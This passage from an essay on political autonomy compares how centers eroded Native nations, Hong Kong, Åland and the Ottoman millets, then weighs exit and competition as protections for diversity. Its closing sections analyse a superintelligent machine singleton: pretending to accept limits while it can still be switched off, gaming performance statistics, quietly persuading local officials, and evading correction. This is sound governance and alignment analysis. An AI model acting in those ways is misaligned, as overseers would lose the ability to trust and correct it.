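Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, and in 1885 it gave federal courts power over serious crimes between Native people on reservations. The government defended this law under Congress's listed power to regulate commerce with the tribes. Justice Miller, in *United States v. Kagama* (1886), called that "a very strained construction" but upheld the law. He blamed the federal government for much of the tribes' "very weakness and helplessness". He reasoned that this weakness created a duty to protect them, "and with it the power", which implies that a center can gain authority over a unit by weakening it.

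Under the resulting doctrine, which lawyers call plenary power, Congress has almost unlimited authority over tribes. The doctrine overrode a consent rule much like those that founders of a singleton might write. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take Kiowa and Comanche reservation land unless three quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress took most of it in 1900 without enough valid signatures, and a Kiowa leader sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that the treaty could not limit Congress.

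Tribes lost the land through allotment, a policy that divided reservations into family plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains reports that the ruling set off a rush of further allotment. Between 1887 and 1934 tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The Kiowa lost more than 90 percent of theirs, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), and in 1955 they shared $2 million in compensation with two other tribes. During the allotment decades the government also sent Native children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages.

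Congress ended allotment in 1934 and encouraged tribes to rebuild their governments. In the 1950s it reversed itself and withdrew recognition from more than 100 tribes and bands. It reversed itself again in the 1970s, and a 1975 law lets tribes run federal services such as schools and clinics. More than 570 recognized tribes now have governments, many with their own police and courts.

The Supreme Court's recent rulings have both limited and expanded state power on reservations. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), it held five to four that Congress had never ended the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, so the state could not prosecute Native people for major crimes there. Congress could still end the reservation, but only by saying so clearly. After one of the five justices in the majority died and was replaced, the Court ruled in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), again five to four, that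 states may prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 1978 law that gives relatives and other Native families preference in fostering or adopting Native children. Before that law, welfare agencies and courts had separated at least a quarter of Native children from their families. Texas objected that family law belongs to the states. Because the threat to the tribes came from a state, a broad reading of Congress's power protected them in this case.

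The *Brackeen* majority said that this power must come from the Constitution, "not the atmosphere", but in November 2025 the Court declined to reconsider *Kagama*. Gorsuch (2025), dissenting with one colleague in *Veneno v. United States*, wrote that plenary power "should make this Court blush". Native self-government has recovered a good deal since 1934, but Congress could still take it away under this doctrine.

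### Hong Kong

When Britain negotiated Hong Kong's future in the 1980s, it could not have defended the city, and its lease on most of the land was due to expire in 1997. The Joint Declaration of 1984 promised that for 50 years from 1997, Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy in everything except defense and foreign affairs, with its own legislature and independent courts. China wrote these promises into a statute, the Basic Law.

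Article 158 of Hong Kong's Basic Law (reproduced in the University of Hong Kong Libraries' *Textual History*) gives the Standing Committee of China's national legislature the power to interpret the law. Hong Kong's courts may interpret it when deciding cases, but the Committee can overrule their reading for future cases. Beijing therefore has Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power to decide how far its own powers extend, which Germany's judges refuse to give the European Union.

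The Committee first used this power in 1999. Hong Kong's highest court had ruled that many mainland children of Hong Kong residents could live in the city. The local government forecast 1.67 million arrivals and asked Beijing to step in. Kellogg (2008) explains in *Excessive Deference or Strategic Retreat* that the episode established the Committee's authority to interpret the Basic Law even when the court had not asked it to. The Committee issued four more interpretations by 2016, only one of them at the court's request. Six elected lawmakers lost their seats because of the last one, which concerned oaths of office. Cheung, in *Unpacking Hong Kong's laws 25 years after handover*, found that Beijing has since issued "decisions" on critical issues instead.

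In 2003 the Hong Kong government dropped a security bill after half a million people marched against it. After the much larger protests of 2019, Beijing wrote a security law itself and imposed it in June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong. Under the law, secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces carry sentences of up to life in prison. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats from half of the legislature to 20 out of 90. It also required a committee to vet every candidate, and nobody can challenge the committee's decisions in court.

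No pro-democracy candidate stood in Hong Kong's December 2025 election, and turnout was 31.9 percent, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026). A week later the city's largest pro-democracy party voted to disband. The publisher Jimmy Lai has since received a 20-year sentence. In June 2026 the government proposed letting the city's leader classify certain crimes as national security offenses (ABC News' *Hong Kong proposes to let city leader decide what counts* (2026)). It then adopted the measure without going through the legislature, as Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* reports.

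A British minister told Parliament in November 2026 that China remains in "ongoing" breach of the Joint Declaration (UK Parliament, *Sino-British Joint Declaration*, 2026). The Hong Kong government replies that the city still has a high degree of autonomy and that Britain has no "right of supervision" (*HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report*, 2026).

The government's claim that Hong Kong is autonomous has some basis. In September 2025 even the vetted legislature voted down a government bill on same-sex partnerships, and the city keeps its own currency and commercial law. Hong Kong Watch's *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong* criticizes British officials for still finding a high degree of autonomy in economic and financial affairs.

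Beijing has largely kept the parts of Hong Kong's autonomy that bring in foreign money and ended those that could produce an opposition. By 2020, Hong Kong had also lost bargaining power, because its economy had gone from about 18 percent the size of mainland China's in 1997 to less than 3 percent.

### The Åland Islands

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Sweden and Finland, with about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland's parliament offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused, and the dispute went to the League of Nations. According to an introduction on Finlex, Finland's legal database, the League gave the islands to Finland in June 1921, and Finland promised to protect their Swedish language, culture and customs. The islanders could appeal to the League if Finland broke this promise.

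This guarantor lasted only 25 years. Spiliopoulou (2025) explains that when the League closed in 1946, the United Nations did not take over its role, and cites a description of the guarantees as "frozen". Åland's autonomy survived, and new laws in 1951 and 1991 extended it.

Finland can change how powers are divided between it and Åland only through the procedure for amending its constitution, and only if Åland's parliament agrees. Finland.fi, a government-backed website, says this amounts to a veto for the islands. Finland's president can strike down an Åland law that exceeds the islands' powers, but must first ask for the Supreme Court's opinion. A joint body with equal numbers of members from each side also examines the law.

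The arrangement disadvantages outsiders. People who move to Åland normally need five years' residence and adequate Swedish before they can vote for its parliament or freely buy land. The islands protect a small language partly by restricting their land market, which many Finns could reasonably resent.

Jansson (2020) found in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* that Åland's autonomy often worked poorly in its first three decades. It has probably lasted because it places little burden on Finland and because ending it would damage relations with Sweden. Swedish is also one of Finland's two national languages, so many Finns on the mainland share an interest in protecting it. Åland has never given Finland as strong a reason to break its promise as Hong Kong's protests gave Beijing, so that promise has not faced a comparable test.

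### The Ottoman millets

Åland's autonomy is territorial. The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of non-territorial autonomy, the kind that Renner and Bauer later proposed for scattered minorities. *Burying the millet system* (Edinburgh University Press Blog, 2025) sets out the traditional account, in which the empire divided its Christians and Jews into three religious communities, called millets, from the mid-fifteenth century, governed by two patriarchs and a chief rabbi in Istanbul. Under this system, an Armenian in Aleppo would marry and divorce under the same church law as an Armenian in Istanbul, while their Muslim neighbors followed Islamic law.

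Historians now doubt that the early Ottoman Empire had a formal millet system. Barkey, in *The Ottoman Millet System*, describes ad hoc negotiations with religious leaders. The encyclopedia entry *Millet System* argues that nineteenth-century reformers largely created the formal system, and that their uniform rules ended the earlier local flexibility. If so, the most famous example of non-territorial autonomy was partly a product of centralization.

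The sultans could govern cheaply because religious leaders kept order and helped collect taxes that the state had too few officials to collect alone. The communities gained a good deal of freedom but not equality. The Zoryan Institute's *Day 2* notes that non-Muslims had a lower legal status and paid a special tax. There was also inequality within the communities. Greek-speaking clergy ran the Orthodox millet, and its Bulgarian members did not get a church of their own until 1870.

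The sultan interpreted these privileges and could withdraw them. In the nineteenth century Russia, France and other powers claimed to protect the empire's Christians, often for their own purposes, and Ottoman rulers increasingly saw Christians as agents of foreign enemies. During the First World War the government deported and massacred the Armenians, killing perhaps a million or more. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a population exchange that removed most of Turkey's remaining Orthodox Christians. A treaty that year promised that the minorities who stayed could keep their own family law, and the League of Nations guaranteed it. Within three years their leaders gave up that right under government pressure, and Turkey introduced one civil code for everyone.

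*The myth of the Ottoman millet system* (2014) suggests that practices like the Ottoman ones could still help minorities today, including scattered groups without a territory. These practices may also worry a center less, because a community with no land can hardly secede. But somebody has to decide who belongs to each community, and religious authorities gain power over members who disagree with them. Israel and Lebanon still leave marriage to religious authorities, so couples of different faiths often have to marry abroad.

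### What the four cases have in common

| Community | Outside guarantor | Cost of repression to the center | Usefulness to the center | Center's belief in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations | None in practice after the early nineteenth century | Low once the army had won | Settlers wanted their land more than their cooperation | Weak until the 1930s, stronger since the 1970s |
| Hong Kong | Britain, with no means of enforcement | Moderate, through sanctions and emigration | High in 1997, now mainly in finance | Weak, because Beijing treats autonomy as delegated |
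| Åland | The League until 1946, and Sweden informally | High for a democracy that values Sweden's friendship | Modest | Strong |
| Millets | Foreign powers with their own aims | High at first, lower as the state grew | High while officials were few | Weak, because privileges depended on the sultan |

Åland is the only one of the four where autonomy has survived without a major loss, and the center's belief that its power is limited also seems strongest there. Being useful to the center gave autonomy narrower protection, covering only what the center wanted and only while it wanted it. A formal guarantor made less difference than one might expect, since the League of Nations guaranteed minority rights in both Finland and Turkey, with very different results.

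Four chosen cases cannot establish causes, though. With four possible explanations and four communities, almost any theory will fit, and other cases could give a different impression. Eritrea, for example, would make consent rules look much weaker than Åland does. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in 1952 as a self-governing unit with its own assembly. Ethiopia steadily took over its institutions and in 1962 pressured the assembly heavily into voting to abolish itself. A thirty-year war followed. A unit's consent protects it only if the center does not control who gives that consent, and Beijing now vets everyone who could give consent on Hong Kong's behalf.

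The belief column is also partly circular, because the main evidence that a center believes in a limit is that it keeps it.

The most informative comparison is between the United States in 1900 and the United States today. The federal government was overwhelmingly strong at both dates, and the plenary power doctrine has survived in weakened form, so neither force nor law explains most of the change in how Congress treated the tribes. Public and official opinion had changed, partly through the work of Native activists. Native people also gained citizenship in 1924 and gradually the vote, and by 1934 settlers already had much of the best land, so restraint required giving up less. Still, the federal government could have ended tribal self-government and instead chose to restore much of it, though it did not restore most of the land.

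A singleton would leave no outside guarantor. Sweden could no longer object on Åland's behalf, and Hong Kong's critics would have no foreign parliament to report to. Hong Kong would also lose most of its usefulness, which came from connecting China to the outside world. How much of a burden repression would be for the center would depend on whether it still needed people to carry it out.

With no foreign powers left, a singleton would also lack one common motive for repression, the fear that a minority is serving a foreign rival. Ottoman rulers feared that Christians were working for Russia, and Beijing justifies its security law partly by the danger of foreign interference. A singleton might therefore tolerate a distinctive minority more easily, though it could still suspect that minority of plotting on its own.

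The *McGirt* rule is one protection that does not depend on an outsider. Under it, judges assume that a unit's autonomy continues until the center openly says otherwise. A determined center could still end that autonomy, but the rule would make it harder to do so through neglect or a vague clause.

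## Leaving and competing: exit as protection for diversity

Since 2021, more than 160,000 people have moved from Hong Kong to Britain under a visa scheme it opened after Beijing imposed its security law on Hong Kong. They could not restore the city's autonomy, but they no longer live under Beijing's rule.

Exit can mean three things. A person can leave one unit for another, for example by moving from Texas to California. A unit can leave a union, as Britain left the European Union. And a person or a unit can leave the top authority altogether, as those Hong Kongers did.

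Nobody could leave a singleton, because everywhere within reach would belong to it. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (A Thousand Nations blog, 2009) calls the difficulty of escaping a public evil "entrapment" and argues that the evil does less harm the easier it is to leave. A bad singleton would entrap everyone completely. Moving between units could still protect people from a bad local government, as long as the center let them move.

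### Tiebout's market for towns

Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) set out the standard economic theory of moving as a kind of voting. Other economists had argued that no market could find the right level of public services, because people understate what they want and hope that others will pay. Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. Parents may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer may pick one with a municipal course.

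Suppose two towns have 100 residents each. One provides a service at level 2 and the other at level 8, but in each town half the residents want 2 and half want 8. As in the example used for Oates's theorem, each person loses the square of the gap between what they want and what they get. Fifty people in each town therefore lose 36 each, for a total of 3,600. If these people swap towns, nobody loses anything, and no official has to ask what anyone wants. If moving costs 20 per person, the swap still leaves them 1,600 better off in total. If it costs 40, nobody moves.

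Tiebout's model has seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and have settled preferences.
2. They know how towns differ in taxes and services, and act on it.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Tiebout imagined everyone living on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm another town.
6. Each set of services has an ideal population, at which the average cost is lowest, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
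7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

Tiebout knew that real people are less mobile and less well informed than his model assumes. He also saw that good places fill up. In his example, a town with 500 yards of beach has services that suit 13,000 people, and anyone else who wants to live there has to accept the next best place.

He suggested that such a town could keep its population steady through zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors". In 1956 America, agreements of that kind often kept Black families out of white suburbs, and a right to leave helps people little if no better place will admit them.

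### Whether people move

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested Tiebout's idea with data on air pollution. They drew evenly spaced half-mile-wide circles over urban California and compared their population changes between 1990 and 2000. Circles near sites that already reported toxic emissions lost 10 to 16 percent of their population relative to unexposed ones. Those where pollution newly appeared lost 5 to 9 percent, and those where it ended gained 5 to 7 percent.

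The effects are much smaller when circles are weighted by population. Existing pollution then reduced the population by about 3 to 5 percent, the end of pollution raised it by about 3 percent, and new pollution had no clear effect in most versions of the analysis. Polluted neighborhoods also became poorer, so the people who stayed or moved in were probably those who could not afford to avoid the pollution.

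This is good evidence that some people move to escape a local nuisance. But a family that moves half a mile can keep its jobs and friends, and often its schools, so the study doesn't show whether people would cross a continent for better laws.

About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. Somin considers this the classic case of voting with one's feet. He notes that poor and badly educated migrants worked out which places would treat them better, even though southern governments tried to keep that information from them. They were also moving to better-paid jobs, so it is hard to say how much of the migration was a response to segregation.

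The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he points out that many Americans prefer Canada's policies to their own country's, but hardly any of them move there. Property, family, friends and work keep people where they are.

Perhaps most people don't need to move for exit to protect them. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. That seems right where a government has to offer everyone the same terms. If it can give a private tax break to whoever threatens to leave, it doesn't need to improve anything for the rest.

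### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond to an organization that is getting worse, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the railway could rely on public money to replace their fares.

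A provincial government might be glad to see its critics go. East Germany expelled some of its dissidents to West Germany, which weakened the opposition at home. But in 1989, tens of thousands of people left through Hungary, and seeing them leave encouraged others to stay and march. Hirschman later concluded that exit and voice can reinforce each other.

East Germans had a rich neighbor that gave them citizenship. A province beneath a singleton could face similar pressure if its people left for other provinces. The singleton itself could not face that pressure, so its subjects would have only voice, without the threat of leaving to back it up.

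### What movers cannot take with them

Leaving does not protect the value of an owner's land, even if the owner sells it. Suppose a field earns its owner 10 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it is worth 200. If the province imposes a permanent tax of 4 a year, the field earns 6 and is worth 120. The owner can sell and leave, but no buyer will pay more than 120, so the owner loses 80 whether they stay or leave.

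Somin argues that local governments have more reason than national ones to exploit landowners, because land can't move, while the people and money they might tax instead can leave a locality more easily than a country. American governments have used their power of compulsory purchase to displace hundreds of thousands of people. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes to transfer the land to private developers.

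Somin adds that businesses that depend on a network, such as telephone companies, are exposed too, because leaving one place makes the whole network less useful. A small language has the same weakness, since a speaker who moves away still knows the language but may have nobody to speak it with.

People who leave a province can't take their land with them, so the usual remedy is a constitutional guarantee of property, which the center has to enforce. Under a singleton, owners couldn't move any property out of the center's reach, so all of it would be as exposed to the center as land is to a province.

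### Three designs built on leaving

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework for society based on the right to leave. Anyone could start a community and try to attract members, but no community could force them to stay. Communities could be as strict as their members liked, and some might abolish private property. Nozick also thought nobody knows enough to plan an ideal society, so people should try out many and abandon the ones that fail.

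The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures communities as islands "operating in a sea of mutual toleration" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). A community need not value freedom or equality, but it must let anyone leave. Kukathas holds that the right to leave is the individual's only fundamental right.

Alexander's version begins with a wizard who gives a ship to any group that wants to settle an empty archipelago. Conservative Christians, believers in unregulated business and people who want to lose weight each settle an island and set its rules. A limited central government, UniGov, handles whatever the islands can't handle separately.

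| Task of the center | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent conquest | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a common army |
| Guarantee departure | Yes | Yes | Yes, with free transport |
| Tell children about other communities | Yes, though he does not say how | No | Yes, in a compulsory class |
| Deal with pollution and similar harms | By settling disputes between communities | Not a main concern | Yes, by force if necessary |
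| Provide somewhere to go | No | No, but the wider society must be open | Yes, a capital that admits anyone |

UniGov has a great deal of power. It collects taxes, limits carbon emissions and enforces strict laws on raising children. It also keeps out media that an island does not want, but sends a teacher to tell that island's children about all the other islands. If somebody leaves a high-tax island after getting an expensive education there, UniGov may charge them extra tax. Alexander added each of these powers to solve a real problem.

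Alexander imagines that the islanders are proud of UniGov, but does not explain what would stop it from abusing its army. Nozick admitted that he had nothing to say about controlling his central authority beyond the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. Both designs protect people well from their own communities, but rely on the same safeguards as any federation to protect them from the central authority.

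### Those least able to leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin makes the best-known objection to relying on exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their place is at home. The people with the strongest reasons to leave are therefore often the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, because a threat to leave isn't credible from someone who has nowhere to go.

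*Group rights, gender justice, and women's self-help groups* makes a similar point with research in an indigenous community in India, where local norms can deny women a say in decisions and the means to survive elsewhere. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat conclude that people must have the capability to leave as well as the freedom.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, concedes most of this. He accepts that elites will usually dominate their groups and that many families will bully their daughters into marriage. He would let a court annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed, but Okin replied that this amounts to telling parents they may coerce a daughter if they can get away with it.

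Kukathas objects mainly to her remedy, because elites who can capture power within a small group can probably capture it at a higher level too, and a state with the power to reform families may use it badly. In Australia, officials who mostly meant well took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, a practice that began to end only in the 1970s.

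Outsiders can also misjudge what people want. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents, while many French feminists saw only subordination in the practice.

To make exit realistic, the center would have to intervene deeply in family life. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, lists proposals to change how communities divide property, conduct marriages and educate children. In 1970, for example, Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that owns everything in common, a share of its assets. Granting a share would have made it much easier for other members to leave, but every departure would then have threatened the colony's common ownership.

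In 2008 Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from the ranch of a polygamous sect after reports of forced underage marriage. Some of the women objected. Within two months the state's highest court ruled that the removal was unjustified, and most of the children went home. But the danger was real, since a jury later convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls.

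Ben-Porath would keep a narrow right to leave and spend more effort on "entrance paths", which help adults find work and a social life outside, much as some countries help immigrants. Young men who left Jeffs's sect, or whom he expelled, often struggled with unemployment and drugs. This help intrudes much less on the community, but it comes too late for a girl whose parents marry her off at 14.

Kukathas's warning is a good argument against giving a center a general mandate to reform cultures. It is a weaker argument against letting the center enforce a minimum marriage age or basic schooling, because his design already needs an authority strong enough to make any community release a member who wants to leave. Founders could list a few such powers by subject, but they should expect the center to try to expand them.

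### When a whole unit leaves

A unit that secedes takes its land and institutions with it, so its people do not have to choose between their homes and their freedom. Constitutions treat secession very differently:

- **European Union.** Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member state leave without the others' consent. Its membership ends two years after it gives notice, unless the two sides agree on another date or all the governments extend the deadline.
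- **Canada.** In the Quebec reference of 1998, the Supreme Court advised that Quebec could not leave on its own authority. But if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate.
- **Ethiopia.** Article 39 of the 1995 constitution gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an unconditional right to secede. Two thirds of the group's legislature must ask for it, and a majority must then approve it in a referendum.
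- **United States.** In *Texas v. White* (1869), a dispute over bonds that Texas had sold during the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that Texas had never legally left. It called the country "an indestructible Union" that a state could leave only through revolution or with the other states' consent.

Britain is the only member state to have used Article 50, giving notice in March 2017 and leaving in January 2020 after three extensions. The deadline put more pressure on Britain than on the EU, because Britain had more to lose from leaving without an agreement. A unit's right to leave a union does not give the same right to the communities inside that unit. Scotland had voted by 62 percent to stay in the EU but had to leave with the rest of the country, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court held that the Scottish Parliament could not call an independence referendum by itself.

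Ethiopia's written rule is the most generous, but no group has seceded under it. A dispute between Tigray's leaders and the federal government led to war in 2020. Canada's rule left open who decides what is "clear". The federal parliament gave that decision to its own lower house in 2000, and Quebec replied with a law stating that a bare majority is enough.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991) that a constitution should not include a right to secede, even though secession is sometimes justified. A unit with that right could threaten to leave in every dispute, which would turn ordinary disagreements into fights over whether the union should survive. A rich region might threaten to leave each year unless its taxes were lowered, for example, and the other units would hesitate to pay for railways or defenses that it could abandon.

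The philosopher Daniel Weinstock replied in 2001 that a constitution can reduce this danger by making secession slow and difficult, for example by requiring repeated votes or a large majority. Political leaders may threaten to leave anyway, but with a procedure in place, everyone at least knows what would have to happen next.

Quebec's history supports both sides. Voters there rejected sovereignty by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent in 1995, and Somin cites the province as a region that a central government subsidizes heavily to discourage secession. Sunstein would call that blackmail. But the threat of secession also helped Quebec protect its language and keep its powers, so it is hard to prevent the blackmail without losing some of that protection.

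A singleton would remove both, because it would not have to take threats of secession seriously. It could still let communities move from one unit to another. Switzerland did this in the Jura, a French-speaking and largely Catholic region of the mostly German-speaking and Protestant canton of Bern. The region voted in 1974 to form its own canton. Its southern districts then voted to stay with Bern, and towns along the new border chose which canton to belong to. The canton of Jura was created in 1979, and the town of Moutier joined it in January 2026.

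Votes like these let a minority escape an unfriendly provincial government without giving up its land. They would not endanger a singleton, so it would have little reason to forbid them. Their main drawback is that every new border creates new minorities, such as the people in Moutier who voted to stay with Bern.

### How competition spreads good practice

Bostrom lists several processes that limit the damage when one state in a world of many fails, none of which would work against a bad singleton. Other states may overtake the failing state, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

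Most of them would still work on a bad province beneath a good singleton. The singleton could forbid invasion and step in when a province failed badly. Competition could also remove bad governments without anyone intervening. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) describes the theory that wasteful local governments lose out as wasteful firms do, while new ones form to serve people whose preferences no existing government meets.

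Units also become more alike as they copy one another. This is good when a province adopts a better cancer treatment. But if every province copies the same fashionable school reform and it fails, there may be no school system left that never tried it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies as a hedge, but this works only if some of them are slow to imitate.

### Races that nobody wanted

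Competition can also push units into choices that none would have made alone. Suppose two provinces have ten firms each and tax each firm 5, so each province collects 50. If one cuts its tax to 4 and attracts five firms from the other, it collects 60 while the other collects 25. The other then matches the cut and wins its firms back, and both end up with 40. Critics call this a race to the bottom. Somin, a libertarian, doubts that such races are common and would often welcome them, because he thinks governments tend to tax and regulate too much.

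Over time, competition can eliminate a way of life. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could support more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years almost everyone farmed, though most people would probably not have chosen it. Assadi names a world government as one of the few things that could stop such a process.

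Competition between governments seems to have held down tax rates on company profits without destroying the tax. The average rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in the 2020s. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies moved 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Yet revenue from these taxes did not fall as a share of rich countries' economies, partly because governments also closed loopholes and profits grew.

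The campaign group Tax Justice Network sees Tiebout's paper as the intellectual foundation of tax competition. But his model does not describe tax havens well, because a company can report its profits in a haven without operating there or using its public services.

Switzerland shows that units can compete for a long time and remain different. Its cantons still tax company profits at rates from about 12 to 20 percent. The center has sometimes limited this competition. In 2006 the small canton of Obwalden tried to attract the rich with an income tax whose rate fell for people earning more than 300,000 francs. The Federal Supreme Court struck it down in 2007 for violating the principle that people should pay according to their means.

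A center that wants to preserve diversity should ask why a unit is giving up a practice. If people in a province drop a long school day because they have seen something better next door, the center has no reason to interfere. It has more reason to step in if they want to keep generous care for the old but can't, because the firms that pay for it keep moving to cheaper provinces. The same applies to a farming community that outside buyers are pricing off its land.

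A minimum tax would help the province that wants generous care, but it would also reduce diversity by forbidding another province from choosing low taxes. Such a tax works only if nearly every government accepts it. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from two of its main rules. A singleton could easily enforce a minimum tax.

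Compensating provinces that lose firms would probably preserve more variety because it would forbid nothing, but those provinces would then depend on the center's money. Letting a community restrict who buys its land, as Åland does, avoids that dependence but keeps out people who may be trying to escape from somewhere worse.

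## What changes when the top authority is a superintelligent machine

Every central authority that has gained power at the expense of its member units has been run by people, many of whom wanted bigger budgets or another term in office. Bostrom argues that a machine singleton might have no such motives. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand its own powers. A machine might even deliberately increase the diversity beneath it if that served its goals.

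Ambition is only one reason central governments grow. Voters also wanted national pensions, and judges let central governments regulate local activities because their small effects on trade added up. Citizens would still ask a machine with no desire for power to do more, and the machine might also find power useful. If it aims to prevent pandemics, it can prevent more of them by controlling farms, airports and laboratories, so it has a reason to take control unless its aims also include a limit on its power.

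### A limit among the machine's aims

Designers could try to make the limit on the machine's authority one of its own aims. A machine that aimed to let the provinces run their own schools, just as it aimed to prevent pandemics, would need no rival or court to restrain it, even though the provinces had nothing to bargain with. This would be better protection than any federation has had, but it depends on three conditions.

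The designers have to specify the limit on the machine's authority correctly. A machine could obey the seemingly clear instruction "Leave schools to the provinces" while offering every province the same excellent free textbooks, until no province wrote its own. If the designers told it to preserve the provinces' cultures instead, it might stop people from changing them.

The limit also has to stay fixed. The machine may rewrite its own software or build successors, and its owners may retrain it. Anyone who can change its aims can remove the limit, and is then the real top authority.

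Finally, other people must be able to tell that the machine has the limit. Good behavior is weak evidence, because a machine that only pretended to accept the limit would also behave well while people could still switch it off. Suppose one machine in ten is pretending, and a test passes every honest machine but catches only 5 percent of the pretenders. A machine that passes still has a 9.5 percent chance of being a pretender. If the test caught 95 percent of them, the chance would fall to about 0.6 percent. But it is hard to know how many a test catches, since the pretenders that pass look just like honest machines.

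### Six tests for a bounded machine

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines whether people could govern even a machine that tries to carry out its mandate. In the paper's "bounded superintelligent authority", the machine is far more capable than any person or institution, but a constitution limits it to one domain. Lower levels keep all other powers and periodically decide whether to renew its authority, and human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.

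Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, after trying each one on an existing institution.

| Test | Existing institution | How that institution does | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens accept its right to rule? | Software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend | A Wisconsin court allowed it in 2016, but only as advice to judges | Structural failure |
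| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Legislators can check inflation, question the bankers and replace them | Failure that better technology might cure |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | The term limit held while others could enforce it | Failure that better technology might cure, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination: can people contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Governments, parliaments and courts can check it, but voters have little influence | Structural failure |
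| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels cannot? | The EU's early warning system | Parliaments can force a review but not a withdrawal | Structural failure |
| Resilience: can everyone else cope if it fails? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Regulators added layers of supervision, but the global board has no power to enforce rules | Structural failure |

A structural failure is one that would persist in any version of the arrangement. Rost thinks better institutions might still solve two of the four problems, by having independent reviewers enforce the mandate (subsidiarity) and by using several machines instead of one (resilience). Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory.

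The legitimacy failure depends on a distinction between hidden reasoning and reasoning people cannot follow. The sentencing software's reasoning was hidden because its maker claimed a trade secret and the court could not force disclosure, but people could have followed it if they had seen it. A superintelligent machine's reasoning might be beyond people even if they could see all of it. If the machine rules well because it thinks in ways people can't, restricting it to arguments they can follow would remove its advantage. People could instead judge it by results, as they judge central banks by inflation, but it would know better than anyone how to improve a statistic without improving what the statistic is supposed to measure.

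Corrigibility is odd because a corrigible machine accepts corrections that it could prevent. Either it wants to accept them, which means someone has already solved the alignment problem, or its design makes resistance impossible, and nobody knows how to design such a capable machine that way. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the machine might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it.

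The paper's most important claim is that checks which fail separately among humans would fail together under a superintelligent machine. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but a committee can still question its governor and a government can replace him. These checks all depend on overseers being able to judge the bank's work for themselves. Nobody could judge the machine's work for themselves, so explanation, questioning and dismissal would all weaken at once.

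This seems right about checks on how well the machine governs, but less so about checks on whether it has stayed within its limits. Residents don't need to understand the machine to tell whether their elected board still runs the local school. They would find it harder to notice if the machine left the board in place and persuaded its members one by one. Founders could therefore better protect the units by writing limits that ordinary people can check, such as a ban on private contact between the machine and local officials.

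### Three ways the mandate could grow

A very capable center can pass an efficiency test in almost any field, so Rost expects constant pressure to widen its mandate. The mandate could widen in three ways, each with its own remedy.

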